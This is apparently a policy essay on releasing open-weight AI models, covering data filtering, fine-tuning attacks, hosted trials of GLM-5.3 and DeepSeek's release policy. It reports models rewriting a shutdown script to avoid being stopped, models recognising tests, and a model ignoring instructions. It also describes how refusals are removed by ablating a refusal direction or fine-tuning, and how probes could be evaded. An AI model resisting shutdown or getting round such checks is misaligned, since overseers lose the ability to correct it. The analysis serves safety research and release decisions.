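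The hacking result probably won't hold for stronger models. Fine-tuning added little because gpt-oss lacked general skills that hacking requires, such as persistence and careful use of tools. A newer model that already has those skills might gain far more from the same 264 puzzles, so each release needs its own test. As of their March 2026 paper, Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported fine-tuning it adversarially before release.

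### Why missing knowledge lasts longer than refusal

Training a model to refuse leaves the dangerous knowledge in its weights. Jain and colleagues (2023), quoted by O'Brien and colleagues, found that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" on top of a model's existing capabilities, "creating the illusion that they have been modified". A little more fine-tuning then restores the capabilities that seemed to be gone.

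Removing a wrapper takes few examples because refusal is a single general behavior. Training a model on 50 examples of answering dangerous questions may lead it to answer such questions on every subject. But training it on 50 facts about viruses adds only those facts. If the knowledge was never in the weights, an attacker has to find it and put it there.

O'Brien and colleagues tested this idea by training language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. They filtered out training text related to biological threats by flagging documents that contained terms from a list and, in one version, using a small AI classifier to check some of the flagged documents. The stricter filter removed about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training, and the researchers saw no decline in the models' unrelated abilities.

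The team then attacked the filtered models by fine-tuning them on scientific papers about the missing subject. The models resisted for 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), more than ten times as long as the best safeguards that researchers had added after training. When the team fine-tuned the filtered models on Wikipedia instead, the models' knowledge of dangerous biology did not change, but the same training had quickly undone circuit breaking.

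The computing cost of the attack was still very small. Each attack took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, which comes to $136 if a chip rents for $4 an hour. As O'Brien and colleagues say, anyone who can manage 100 steps can almost certainly manage a few thousand more. They think an attacker's main difficulty would be getting good data. They used papers from a benchmark that is a fairly harmless stand-in for real weapons knowledge. Creating that benchmark and its companion datasets cost more than $200,000. Dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble, but nobody has measured how much an attacker would need.

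These experiments used small models that hadn't been trained to follow instructions, and measured knowledge through multiple-choice questions and similar tests. Such tests can be misleading. On the original biology benchmark, always choosing the longest answer gave a score of 46%, so the team removed questions that models could guess without reading them. A score on the remaining questions measures factual knowledge, which is only part of what it takes to make a weapon.

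### Where filtering fails

A model doesn't need to have learned a fact if someone puts it in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions that were easy to answer with the relevant paper's abstract and hard for a non-expert without it. Models trained on filtered data did well when given the abstract. Circuit breaking prevented this, so it complements filtering, but no combination of the two resisted an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

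How much this matters depends on what the attacker already has. Somebody who has found the right paper can read it, so a model that repeats its contents adds little. But human experts are better than novices at finding and connecting specialist information, and a model that knows the subject may have the same advantage over a filtered one. Casper and colleagues say nobody had tested this directly in large models.

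Filtering also seems to work better on knowledge than on behaviour. When other researchers removed toxic text from training data, their models weren't consistently harder to make toxic by fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because being rude, unlike culturing a virus, requires no precise information. If they're right, filtering can't guarantee that a derivative will be honest or well-intentioned. Even if a developer deleted every story about deceptive AI from the training data, other people could still train the model to have hidden aims.

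Teaching a model false information about biological threats didn't help either, though the team hoped confident false beliefs would be harder to correct than ignorance. Training on the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores, possibly because even wrong biology familiarised them with the subject.

Partial filtering may achieve very little. When training gpt-oss, OpenAI filtered for hazardous material and roughly halved the text from several biology-related datasets. Wallace and colleagues found no clear difference in biology between gpt-oss and o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology text had not been halved. Important facts tend to appear in many documents, so a model trained on half of them may still learn most of the facts. Casper and colleagues warn that such comparisons are difficult because developers rarely disclose how much they filtered.

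Filtering also works less well when the dangerous skill is closely related to a useful one, as hacking is to programming. Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, tried filtering on Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model's hacking ability rose as training continued, although nobody had set out to teach it this. Moonshot traced the rise to security material in the later training text and to security tasks in the reinforcement learning. It removed both and kept the general programming tasks.

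Moonshot's own test gives a model three attempts to exploit each of a set of recently disclosed flaws in real software. A version of Kimi K3.1 Pro trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81%. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The cuts doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but prevented only about a sixth of the 57.2-point gain over Kimi K3 that the new model would have made without them. The remaining gain apparently came from general improvement in programming.

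Moonshot also started filtering later than O'Brien and colleagues, who filtered from the beginning. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained version of Kimi K3, so whatever K3 had learned about security from its original training text was already in the weights. The released version scored 81%, but someone who fine-tuned it on security tasks might recover the missing 9.5 points with little effort, since the same base had reached 90.5% when Moonshot included such material.

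Maier praises Moonshot for publishing a comparison with and without the hacking data, which few developers do. The comparison is useful mainly because it shows that removing the data had only a modest effect. Without the comparison, people could easily have taken "we removed the hacking data" to mean that the model couldn't hack.

### Whether findings about internals survive fine-tuning

All of these experiments measure behaviour. If fine-tuning mostly adds a thin wrapper, the underlying computations should stay largely the same, and a developer's mechanistic understanding of the original model might carry over to its derivatives. Several studies have looked for computations that persist through fine-tuning.

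A circuit is a group of components inside a model that together carry out a particular task. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024), Prakash and colleagues studied how the language model Llama-7B tracks objects, such as which box contains the apple. They found that versions fine-tuned on other tasks, including arithmetic, used the same circuit. Fine-tuning on mathematics made the models better at tracking objects by improving the existing mechanism rather than building a new one.

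Other researchers use sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity down into "features" that each tend to correspond to a recognisable concept. Training an autoencoder is expensive, so it matters whether one trained on a base model (one that has only learned to predict text) also works on the chat model made from it. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reviews research on this question and finds that the autoencoder often does work on the chat model. One exception is Google's Gemma v1 2B, whose base-model features described the chat model's activity poorly.

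*DLM-Scope* (2026) found the same pattern in Dream-7B, a language model that fills in a text gradually instead of writing from left to right. At five of the six layers examined, an autoencoder trained on the base model worked almost as well on the instruction-tuned version as one trained on that version. It did worse at the deepest layer, which seems to change more when a model learns to follow instructions.

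Linear probes can also transfer. These are simple classifiers that read a property, such as whether a statement is true, from a model's internal activity. *Linear Probes Transfer* cites a 2025 study by Shrivastava and Holtzman which found that probes trained on base models often work on the instruction-tuned versions, and its title reports the same for distilled models. It also quotes a finding about "sleeper agents", models that researchers train to misbehave under certain conditions. Internal signals of this behaviour carried over between sleeper agents with different hidden goals if they shared a base model, but not between different base models.

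That last result is encouraging for anyone who has to check derivatives, because a developer could publish a detector for one base model and people might be able to use it on many of that model's derivatives.

Researchers can also compare a model before and after fine-tuning to study only what changed. A crosscoder, for example, learns a single set of features for both models and identifies those that only one of them has. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) compared a model's features before and after fine-tuning on mathematics problems. Switching off the features that had changed most made the model's mathematics scores fall rapidly, while switching off randomly chosen features did little harm, so the changes that mattered were concentrated in a few features. If this is generally true, a company that downloads a derivative could inspect it with fairly little effort by starting from the original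 developer's analysis and examining the differences.

This evidence comes mostly from small models and ordinary training. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026), for instance, covers one model with a billion weights and states that it is unclear whether the patterns hold for other sizes or kinds of fine-tuning. More importantly, the people who made these derivatives weren't trying to defeat the tools. An attacker could train a model specifically to make a published probe stop working, and could test the model against that probe along the way.

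A finding about a model may not hold for a modified version, even if the tool used to make the finding still works. Suppose a developer builds a probe that detects lying and uses it to show that its model lies very rarely. Somebody then fine-tunes the model to deceive customers. If the probe still works, anyone who runs it on the derivative can detect the lies. But the developer's finding is false of the derivative, and whoever fine-tuned the model is unlikely to run the probe. A developer that hosts its model can run the probe on every conversation.

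### Absent or merely suppressed

Mechanistic understanding could still help a developer decide whether to publish a model, by showing whether a capability is missing from the weights or only hidden. This matters for an open-weight release because an attacker may be able to restore a hidden capability in minutes, but may need months of data collection to add a missing one. The two cases can look identical from outside, since a model that doesn't know how to culture a virus and a model trained to feign ignorance may both say "I don't know".

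Studying a model's internals can reveal how easily its safeguards can be removed. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi et al., 2024) found that refusal in each of 13 open chat models depended on one simple pattern of internal activity. Blocking that pattern stopped the models from refusing and hardly changed their other abilities. A developer that knew this before releasing a model's weights would have a good reason not to count refusals as protection. The discovery also gave hobbyists an easy way to make uncensored models, so publishing this kind of research has a downside.

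Showing that something is absent is much harder. Researchers now mostly infer absence from tampering experiments. If a model still can't do something after every attack they have tried, they conclude that it probably lacks the necessary machinery. O'Brien and colleagues cite several papers that make this argument.

The inference is imperfect because failed attacks can't strictly establish the minimum cost at which anybody could give a model a dangerous ability. If testers succeed with an attack that costs $5,000, they know the minimum is at most $5,000. If they spend $5 million and fail, they have learned that their own methods don't work at that price, but somebody else might have a method that works for $500. A long series of varied failures is still decent evidence that the minimum is high.

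A developer that wants to publish a model's weights needs to know the minimum effort an attacker would need to give the model a dangerous capability. Mechanistic understanding could help estimate this minimum if researchers could show that the model has no representation of the relevant concepts and no partly built circuits that a little training would complete. An attacker would then have to teach the model the material almost from scratch, and the developer could estimate the effort from how much data models usually need to learn a subject.

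No one can yet reliably tell whether knowledge is missing from a model or only suppressed. An autoencoder that finds no feature for a concept may have missed it. O'Brien and colleagues say that little research has examined what ignorance looks like inside a model, and the UK AI Security Institute also lists this as a major open problem. *Deep Ignorance* provides a good starting point, since it released filtered models alongside an unfiltered one of identical design, and also versions with circuit breaking. Any proposed method for telling the two apart should sort these models correctly before a developer relies on it for a release.

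Until such a method exists, the best evidence probably combines thorough filtering from the start of training, well-resourced attacks by people who didn't design the defence, and whatever internal evidence researchers can get. The UK AI Security Institute's safeguards researchers likewise regard data curation and audits with full model access as two of the most important techniques for open-weight releases.

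### What a well-funded group can train in

Someone could object that this effort is pointless, because understanding the original weights doesn't limit what a determined group can add to them. Fine-tuning can change every weight, so a group with enough money and data could turn the published model into almost any model of that size. Even a perfect mechanistic understanding of the original would then not help anyone understand the result.

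This is correct if budgets are unlimited, and it means that a developer can never promise that every derivative of its model will be safe. But a group with an unlimited budget could also train its own dangerous model without the published weights. The release saves an attacker money compared with the next-best starting point, which may be another open model. The attackers who matter most are those who could afford to make a dangerous model from the released weights but not from that alternative. OpenAI's imagined attacker, who has several million dollars but couldn't build gpt-oss from scratch, belongs to this group.

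In the earlier pathogen example, publishing the dangerous model caused an expected 7,200 units of harm, against a benefit of 36 units. Because the harm is so much larger than the benefit, publication is worthwhile only if the chance that people can put the model to this use is below 0.5%.

Now suppose that the developer filters the training data so well that restoring the knowledge costs $500,000, and that this deters groups responsible for nine-tenths of the risk. The expected harm falls to 720 units and the threshold rises to 5%. If the most capable groups could easily pay, and those deterred accounted for only half the risk, the threshold would rise only to 1%. How much a higher cost helps therefore depends on how much of the risk comes from groups it does not deter.

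The cost of modifying a model is much less of a barrier if people share their modified versions. Once somebody has removed a model's refusals and uploaded the result, everyone else can download it. Thousands of uncensored models are already on Hugging Face, so the cost of removing refusals matters only for the first volunteer, who may do it for fun. Restored weapons knowledge might spread less readily, because a group that has spent $500,000 on a secret weapons programme has good reasons not to publish its model, and a hosting site would have good reasons to remove it. But a single leak from that group would be enough to make the model available to others.

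The cost of restoring a capability also tends to fall after publication, as computers get cheaper, attackers share better methods, and stronger models help them write training data. The published copies keep the defences they had at release. A developer that estimates the cost at $500,000 should therefore also estimate what it will be in three years, when people may still be using the weights.

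## What can be learned before weights are published

A developer that plans to publish a model's weights can host the model first and see what goes wrong. Casper and colleagues call for more research on such staged deployment, because a developer that notices unexpected uses while access is still limited can change its safeguards or its release plans. In the earlier calculation, half a month of hosting nearly doubled the expected value of publishing, but only because the trial was certain to reveal any flaw. Real hosted trials miss some flaws, especially those that appear only when someone alters the weights.

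### GLM-5.3's two weeks as a hosted model

Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 through its coding subscription service on 14 August 2026 and promised to release the weights within two weeks, according to SiliconANGLE's *Z.ai debuts GLM-5.3 with long-horizon coding, cybersecurity upgrades* (2026).

The model's skill at hacking caused the delay. GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had released in June, and all the improvement came from further training. Z.ai wrote on the model's Hugging Face page that cyber capability "developed faster than we expected". On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn real software flaws into working attacks, the score rose from 24.4% to 54.4%.

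Z.ai expected the model to get better at security work. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company had specifically trained it to find vulnerabilities. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* explains that the company had not planned for the model to become so much better at exploiting the flaws it found.

*The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) quotes Z.ai's launch post for GLM-5.3, which said the company was "taking a staged approach to release." Selected security partners would evaluate the model first, in controlled settings. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* reports that ordinary subscribers could already use the model for coding, but Z.ai limited its most sensitive security functions to partners and verified users.

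Cornelißen says the weights were published on 28 August, 14 days after the launch. *GLM-5.3: the weights, the licence and the benchmark method* says they appeared on 25 August, which would make the hosted stage 11 days long.

### What changed before publication

Baptista and Chen's account of the GLM-5.3 launch lists several protections that Z.ai told reporters it had added to the model. Z.ai also published the weights under a new licence. GLM-5.2 had the MIT licence, which lets anyone use a model for almost anything. The new licence is nearly as permissive, but a company that rents out access to AI models and has annual revenue above $10 billion must pass a Z.ai security review before using GLM-5.3 commercially.

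| Measure | Effect on Z.ai's hosted model | Effect on a downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|
| Screening risky requests | Z.ai can block them | None, unless the user installs a similar filter |
| Monitoring the model's work | Z.ai can notice an attack and close the account | None |
| Training the model to refuse malicious tasks | The model refuses some of them | The same at first, until someone removes it |
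| Security review in the licence | Not applicable | Binds a few very large hosting companies |

The only technical protection that comes with the weights is refusal training, which people can usually remove cheaply. The licence could stop a large cloud company from offering the model carelessly, but a criminal with a downloaded copy has no reason to obey it. Z.ai acknowledged at launch that it could not control how people modified or used the model once the weights were public.

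It is unclear how much the two-week delay improved even the refusals. Z.ai's page for the model gives many benchmark scores but no safety results and no comparison of the model before and after the delay. Cornelißen concludes that outsiders can't judge what the delay achieved.

Later tests suggest that the published safeguards were weak. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026), Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic used simple techniques to bypass them between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, and it was comparing a model anyone can download with models it hosts behind its own filters. Even so, a bypass rate of at least 64% makes it unlikely that the refusal training did much. The safeguards may have been weaker before the delay, but nobody outside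 Z.ai can tell without an earlier measurement.

Independent evidence of the model's abilities also arrived after the weights were published. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published its assessment on 17 September and, as Fasano and colleagues report, rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at cyber tasks. In October the security firm Irregular found that the model completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) adds that the model repeatedly ignored instructions in separate tests. Japan's AI Safety Institute published its assessment on 30 October and found the model more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to the Japanese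 news site 日本時事新聞 (2026).

Z.ai's partners may have learned some of this during the hosted stage, but they did not publish it in time for anyone else to object. Outside evaluators sometimes wait for the weights before testing a model. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) said in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that it intended to test another Chinese model, Kimi K3, once its weights were public. Such a test can warn defenders, but it comes too late to affect the decision to publish the weights.

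None of these assessments describes a real attack carried out with GLM-5.3, but that is only mildly reassuring, because nobody can monitor what people do with private copies and attackers rarely announce which model they used. By 6 September the model's page showed 410,074 downloads and 37 compressed versions. There is evidence that some attackers use open tools. Axios reports that in August researchers at the firm Dream found open-source AI agents behind an automated attack on Taiwan's government.

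The delay may have been more useful as a head start for defenders than as a trial. Z.ai already knew on 14 August that the model was good at hacking. It offered to scan open-source projects for bugs, and each bug that a project fixed before the weights came out was one fewer for attackers to find. Two weeks isn't long for this, because someone has to write each fix and then everyone who uses the software has to install it.

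### Why hosted experience transfers only in part

If a hosted model can break into a simulated bank, a downloaded copy can too. Evidence of danger from a hosted trial therefore applies almost fully to the published weights, but evidence of safety applies much less, however carefully the developer monitors the trial.

Users of a hosted model normally can't alter its weights, so watching them use it doesn't show what the model could do after further training. GLM-5.2 scored 24.4% on ExploitBench, and GLM-5.3, the product of more training on the same base, scored 54.4%. If Z.ai had hosted GLM-5.2 for a year and watched every conversation, it would have learned a great deal about that model but not that more training could raise the score this much. Anyone who downloaded GLM-5.2 in June had the same starting point, although few had Z.ai's computers or its large collection of training tasks.

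A hosted trial also runs with guardrails in place. If a filter blocks a request before it reaches the model, the developer doesn't see how the model would have responded. In July, CAISI made a related point about its tests of GLM-5.2. The tests measured how well the safeguards withstood manipulative prompts, but people who host the model themselves can circumvent the safeguards regardless of the test results.

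Finally, the people who use a hosted model during a trial differ from those who would use the released weights. Someone planning a serious crime has good reason to avoid a service that keeps records and can close accounts, and to wait for the weights. Cornelißen argues that the release helps attackers less than the headlines suggested, because anyone who can afford hardware for GLM-5.3 could already have paid about $20 for access to a hosted model. But the provider of a hosted model can block a user, which nobody can do when the user runs the model at home. The trial therefore probably misses cautious attackers, who may be the most capable.

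These differences hardly matter for flaws like excessive flattery. Users encounter such flaws in ordinary conversations, filters don't usually hide them, and they appear without changes to the weights. Hosting a model for a few months before publishing its weights should be a good way to find them.

### The same model with and without guardrails

Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), published in November, gives a rough idea of how much guardrails can hide. It tested the model through an API, with and without additional guardrails. DeepSeek commissioned the work, but Concordia designed, ran and interpreted the tests. The two agreed on the fee beforehand, and DeepSeek had no power to revise or veto the findings.

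One set of tests checked whether the model would interfere with a shutdown script, a short program meant to stop it. The model rewrote the script to avoid being shut down in 40% of relevant cases without guardrails and in 12% with them. A developer that had seen only the guarded version would have underestimated the unguarded rate by a factor of more than three.

Neither figure is a good estimate of what would happen in normal use. Concordia found that the model often appeared to recognise that it was being tested, particularly in the shutdown tests, and warned readers to interpret those results carefully. A model that recognises a test might behave better than usual, or it might treat the script as a puzzle to solve. The gap between the two conditions is probably more informative than either figure alone, though recognising the test could have affected one condition more than the other.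 A month earlier, AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) had reported that a Chinese AI-safety group found DeepSeek's latest model could still disable software intended to shut it down.

The gap also appeared outside shutdown scripts. Concordia attacked the model with jailbreaks that adapted to its responses, which lowered its safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the type of risk. Guardrails improved its robustness by 18.2 to 47.3 points and helped most with biological risks. That is awkward for a developer considering publishing the weights, because a single misuse could do the most harm in biology, and the guardrails would stay on the developer's servers.

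A developer can correct for much of this before it publishes the weights. It can switch the guardrails off and run its own tests, as Concordia did. It can also record the requests that the filters block during the hosted stage and test in an isolated system how the model would have responded to them. It can't safely test an unguarded version by giving it to the general public for two weeks.

### How much a clean trial should reassure

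Suppose a developer thinks there is a probability *p* that its model has a serious flaw, and runs a trial that would catch such a flaw with probability *q*. If the trial finds nothing, the remaining probability of a flaw is

p(1 − q) / (1 − pq)

For example, if 100 of 1,000 models are flawed, *p* is 10%. If *q* is 0.9, the trial catches 90 of the flawed models. Of the 910 that pass, 10 are flawed, or 1.1%, which is below the 2% threshold for open weights in the earlier example. If *q* is only 0.2, the trial catches 20, and 80 of the 980 that pass are flawed, or 8.2%. This is close to the original 10%, so the developer has learned very little.

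| Chance of a flaw before the trial | After a clean trial, q = 0.2 | After a clean trial, q = 0.5 | After a clean trial, q = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.0% | 2.6% | 0.5% |
| 10% | 8.2% | 5.3% | 1.1% |
| 20% | 16.7% | 11.1% | 2.4% |

A 0.9 probability that a trial catches flattery seems reasonable. For a flaw that appears only after somebody modifies the weights, 0.2 is more plausible, and even that assumes the developer or its partners modify the weights themselves during the trial. If the chance of a flaw starts at 10%, a trial has to catch about 82% of flaws to reduce it to 2%. To reduce it to 0.5%, the level below which publication was worthwhile in the earlier pathogen example, the trial would have to catch about 95%.

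A longer trial helps only with flaws that hosted use can reveal. Suppose the 10% chance of a flaw consists of a 5% chance of one that users would notice and a 5% chance of one that appears only after modification. If a hosted trial would catch nine-tenths of the first kind and none of the second, and it finds nothing, the chance of a flaw is still 5.8%. Extending the trial until it would catch every noticeable flaw lowers that chance only to 5.3%.

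If the developer keeps the original trial and adds worst-case fine-tuning that catches 80% of the flaws that appear after modification, the remaining chance falls to 1.6%. With these numbers, the two kinds of test are enough only when used together.

The formula depends on *q*, which a developer might be tempted to overestimate. One way to measure it is to plant known flaws in copies of the model and count how many the testers find without being told what to look for. This would work better for ordinary flaws than for kinds nobody has thought of.

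If the developer finds a flaw and retrains the model, it has no clean result for the new version, which has not been through the trial. Z.ai said it would use its two weeks to test GLM-5.3 and strengthen its safeguards. If it retrained the model on day ten to strengthen them, the published version had at most four days of hosted use before release.

### Whether openness produces the understanding

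Much research on models' internals requires the weights. If developers had to withhold them until researchers thoroughly understood the models, that research might never happen.

Casper and colleagues note that the 2025 release of DeepSeek R1 enabled independent safety research on a model close to the frontier, and cite work by the interpretability company Goodfire. AISI (2026) says that some safety research needs weights, including some of its own Model Transparency team's work. The autoencoder study of Dream-7B also needed the weights, as did the work by Arditi and colleagues on refusal. If those weights had been secret, only the developers could have done this work, and they might not have published the results.

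This is a serious objection to any rule that would stop all open-weight releases until mechanistic understanding is complete, but a much weaker reason to publish a particular dangerous model. Findings about R1's internals can improve the next model and help R1's users defend themselves, but they can't be used to withdraw R1.

In Gans's analysis, even a planner worried about harm might accept some irreversible use when nothing else would reveal the danger. The objection therefore justifies publishing a risky model only if researchers could not learn the same things another way.

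### Access for vetted researchers

A developer can let chosen outsiders work with a model's weights without publishing them. These outsiders could read the model's internal activity, train probes on it and try to restore dangerous capabilities by fine-tuning. In principle, they could do nearly everything a research group does with a downloaded model.

For very large models, access through the developer's servers might even be better than a download. Most university laboratories don't have the computers to run the full version of GLM-5.3, but they could start work with an account on those servers that includes computing time.

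Every group that receives a copy of the weights adds to the chance of a leak. That chance should be lower if researchers work on the developer's computers, but then the developer can watch what they do and end their access. Researchers may be reluctant to spend a year on a model that its owner could retire next month. According to AISI, one benefit of open weights is that providers can't change or deprecate them.

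A bigger weakness is that the developer chooses the researchers. It can leave out its critics, or require researchers to get its approval before publishing. Concordia's agreement with DeepSeek shows that better terms are possible, and a developer could apply the same terms to research on weights. Still, 20 approved groups will have fewer ideas than the thousands of people who might examine a published model, and other scientists can't repeat an experiment unless they get access too. Vetted access can provide the evidence for a particular release decision, but it can't replace research by the whole field.

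### Hosted fine-tuning

A developer can also let customers train their own versions of the model on its servers. This addresses the main gap in an ordinary hosted trial, which is that customers can't modify the model, and the developer can still delete those versions.

Researchers have already learned a lot this way. Casper and colleagues point out that several papers used fine-tuning services to show how easily people can tamper with models. Betley and colleagues used GPT-4o, whose weights have never been public, in their insecure-code experiment. If thousands of customers fine-tune a model for ordinary purposes, the developer can test their versions and see how often safeguards fail by accident. That should raise *q* substantially for accidental side effects.

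Hosted fine-tuning reveals less about deliberate attacks. A fine-tuning service usually offers one or two training methods, and customers can't merge the model with another, delete some of its weights or compress it. The developer may also screen the training data. These restrictions are sensible for a hosted product, but they prevent customers from testing the modifications an attacker would make with published weights. The developer would have to test those itself or ask vetted researchers to do it. Customers also can't inspect the model's internals, so they can find out that it has changed for the worse but not which computation changed.

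### Weaker models that are already open

Researchers don't necessarily need the newest model. Thousands of open models already exist and would remain available if the next one were withheld. An older model is often good enough for developing methods, such as a better way to train probes or a test for whether knowledge is absent or merely suppressed, and it is also cheaper to run.

Open-weight models aren't far behind closed ones, at least at hacking. AISI found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months before it. A researcher restricted to open models would therefore be studying abilities that the best closed models had reached only months earlier.

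Some findings about an earlier model may carry over directly to a new one. Probes trained on one version of a model often work on another version with the same base, and GLM-5.3 shares its base with GLM-5.2, whose weights had been available since June. Outside researchers could have spent two months building probes for GLM-5.2, and Z.ai could then have checked in an afternoon whether those probes worked on GLM-5.3. This would have given Z.ai some evidence about the new model's internals without publishing anything.

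Studying earlier or weaker models may not reveal the important facts about a new one. Z.ai could not have learned how good GLM-5.3 was at building attacks by studying GLM-5.2, because most of that ability came from the later training. The same could be true of hidden aims. If only a very capable model can recognise when its developers are testing it and adjust its behaviour, weaker models won't contain the mechanism that researchers need to find. Researchers can build their tools and practise using them on an open model, but somebody still has to use those tools on the new model before its weights are published.

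## Judging a release against models already available

Open models that already exist also affect how much harm the next one can do. Suppose a developer wants to publish a model that is good at breaking into old office routers, and a rival published an equally good one last month. Nobody could recall the new model, so under premise 6 the developer needs to understand it very well before releasing it. But a criminal can use the rival's model to break into routers whether or not the new one is released.

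People who find this persuasive think a developer should judge a release only by the risk it adds, called its marginal risk. If they are right, publishing weights doesn't always call for the highest bar for understanding the model. The bar could be quite low for a model that resembles one anybody can already download.

### From a criticism of misuse studies to a test for releases

OpenAI reasoned this way about GPT-2 in 2019, once other groups had replicated the model. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues turned the idea into a method in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They objected that studies of misuse often showed a model doing something harmful but didn't examine how easily people could do the same thing without it, for example with a search engine.

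Their method has six steps. An assessor says who would misuse the model and how, then describes the risk that exists without open models and the defences that already deal with it. Next the assessor gathers evidence of how much risk open models add, considers how easily society could defend against the added risk, and states the remaining uncertainties and assumptions. For example, criminals already write phishing emails by hand and email providers already filter them, so a model that writes them faster adds risk only if more people fall for them.

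Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to earlier studies and concluded that the research was insufficient to characterise the marginal risk of open models. This was a fair criticism of people who had called the risk high, but it is not evidence that the risk is low. They were also writing about models from early 2024, which were far weaker than today's.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* compares a release with existing models and other technologies. This baseline is broad because "existing models" includes hosted ones. Cornelißen's argument about GLM-5.3, that attackers could already have paid about $20 for a hosted model, depends on including them. But unlike a published model, a hosted model can drop out of the baseline, because its developer can block an attacker or withdraw the model. A developer that counts a hosted model as equivalent to its own published weights therefore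 understates what publication adds.

The comparison should also cover benefits. In the earlier expected-value model, publishing weights breaks even at a 2% chance of a serious flaw. If an equal model is already public and the new one would therefore add only a tenth as much harm, the break-even chance rises to 20%. But if most users could have used the existing model instead, the new one may also add only a tenth as much benefit, which brings the break-even chance back to 2%. A developer that counts only the added harm but the whole benefit will publish too readily.

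The availability of similar models doesn't always reduce a release's added benefit and added risk equally. A hospital whose lawyers won't let it use a Chinese model gains a lot from an American equivalent, while a criminal probably doesn't care where a model comes from. In a case like this, the marginal view gives a reason to publish.

### DeepSeek's three levels

DeepSeek, the Chinese developer of the R1 and V4 models, adopted a version of this view in a 12-page summary of its systemic-risk policy, published on 3 December 2026. By the next day the document was no longer on the company's website, according to 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), a Chinese news report that relied on saved copies. It is unclear whether the policy will stand in this form.

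DeepSeek offers its models both as a hosted service and as downloads. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) explains that the company approves the two separately, so a model cleared for hosting doesn't automatically qualify for open-weight release. This follows the order in premise 6, at least for a single model.

The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Manipulation includes deceiving large numbers of people or swaying individuals who make important decisions. 赵 (2026), in *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛*, defines loss of control as a state in which people can no longer reliably steer, modify or shut down a model.

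In each domain, DeepSeek asks what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available safeguards reduce the risk enough. The answer to the third question can depend on whether the model is hosted or its weights are published, so DeepSeek tests every candidate for open-weight release without service-level guardrails. Those guardrails had made a large difference in Concordia AI's November tests.

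DeepSeek then compares the model with both the strongest open-weight models and the leading closed ones, and assigns it a level. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) notes that DeepSeek does this separately for each domain and ignores overall benchmark rankings. A model that is mediocre at most tasks could still be the best in the world at manipulating people.

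| Level | The model's ability in one risk domain | What DeepSeek requires before publishing weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The standard evaluation |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | A red-line analysis, strict mitigations, tests without guardrails, consideration of a staged release, and approval by the ethics committee |
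| L3 | Equal to or above the leading closed models | A red-line analysis showing a documented safety margin, and approval by the ethics committee |

DeepSeek bases its red lines, or limits on acceptable risk, on a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. At L2, the company also prioritises mitigations that still work after release, as 程 (2026) reports in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*. This should favour measures such as filtering the training data, because people can quickly remove refusal training.

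If DeepSeek judges the remaining risk unacceptable, it won't go ahead. Its options include pausing the release, substituting another version of the model and removing the dangerous capability (凤凰网科技, *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线*, 2026).

Cornelißen treats a capable hosted model as a reason to worry less about publishing a similar one, whereas DeepSeek's policy sets the strictest conditions for models that match the best hosted ones. DeepSeek takes such a match as a warning that nobody has yet made this much ability permanently available, which seems the better use of the comparison.

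### What DeepSeek leaves to judgement

L3 can still allow a release. If the best closed models are still poor at manipulating voters, for example, a model that matches them could be well short of the red line, and DeepSeek could publish it. The decision then depends on the size of the safety margin. ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits and hasn't committed to publishing its full analyses of the margin for top-level models.

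The committee that gives approval is internal, with at least seven members from DeepSeek's management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, though outside experts may join when necessary, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*. Several of those teams presumably want their models to reach as many people as possible. DeepSeek separates the staff who evaluate a model from those who manage its release, which should help, but both groups work for the same company.

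DeepSeek promises that each model's published description will summarise the test results, including any from external testers, and give the reasons for release. Readers could then check whether DeepSeek had tested a model without guardrails, but it would be much harder for them to check whether the margin was big enough.

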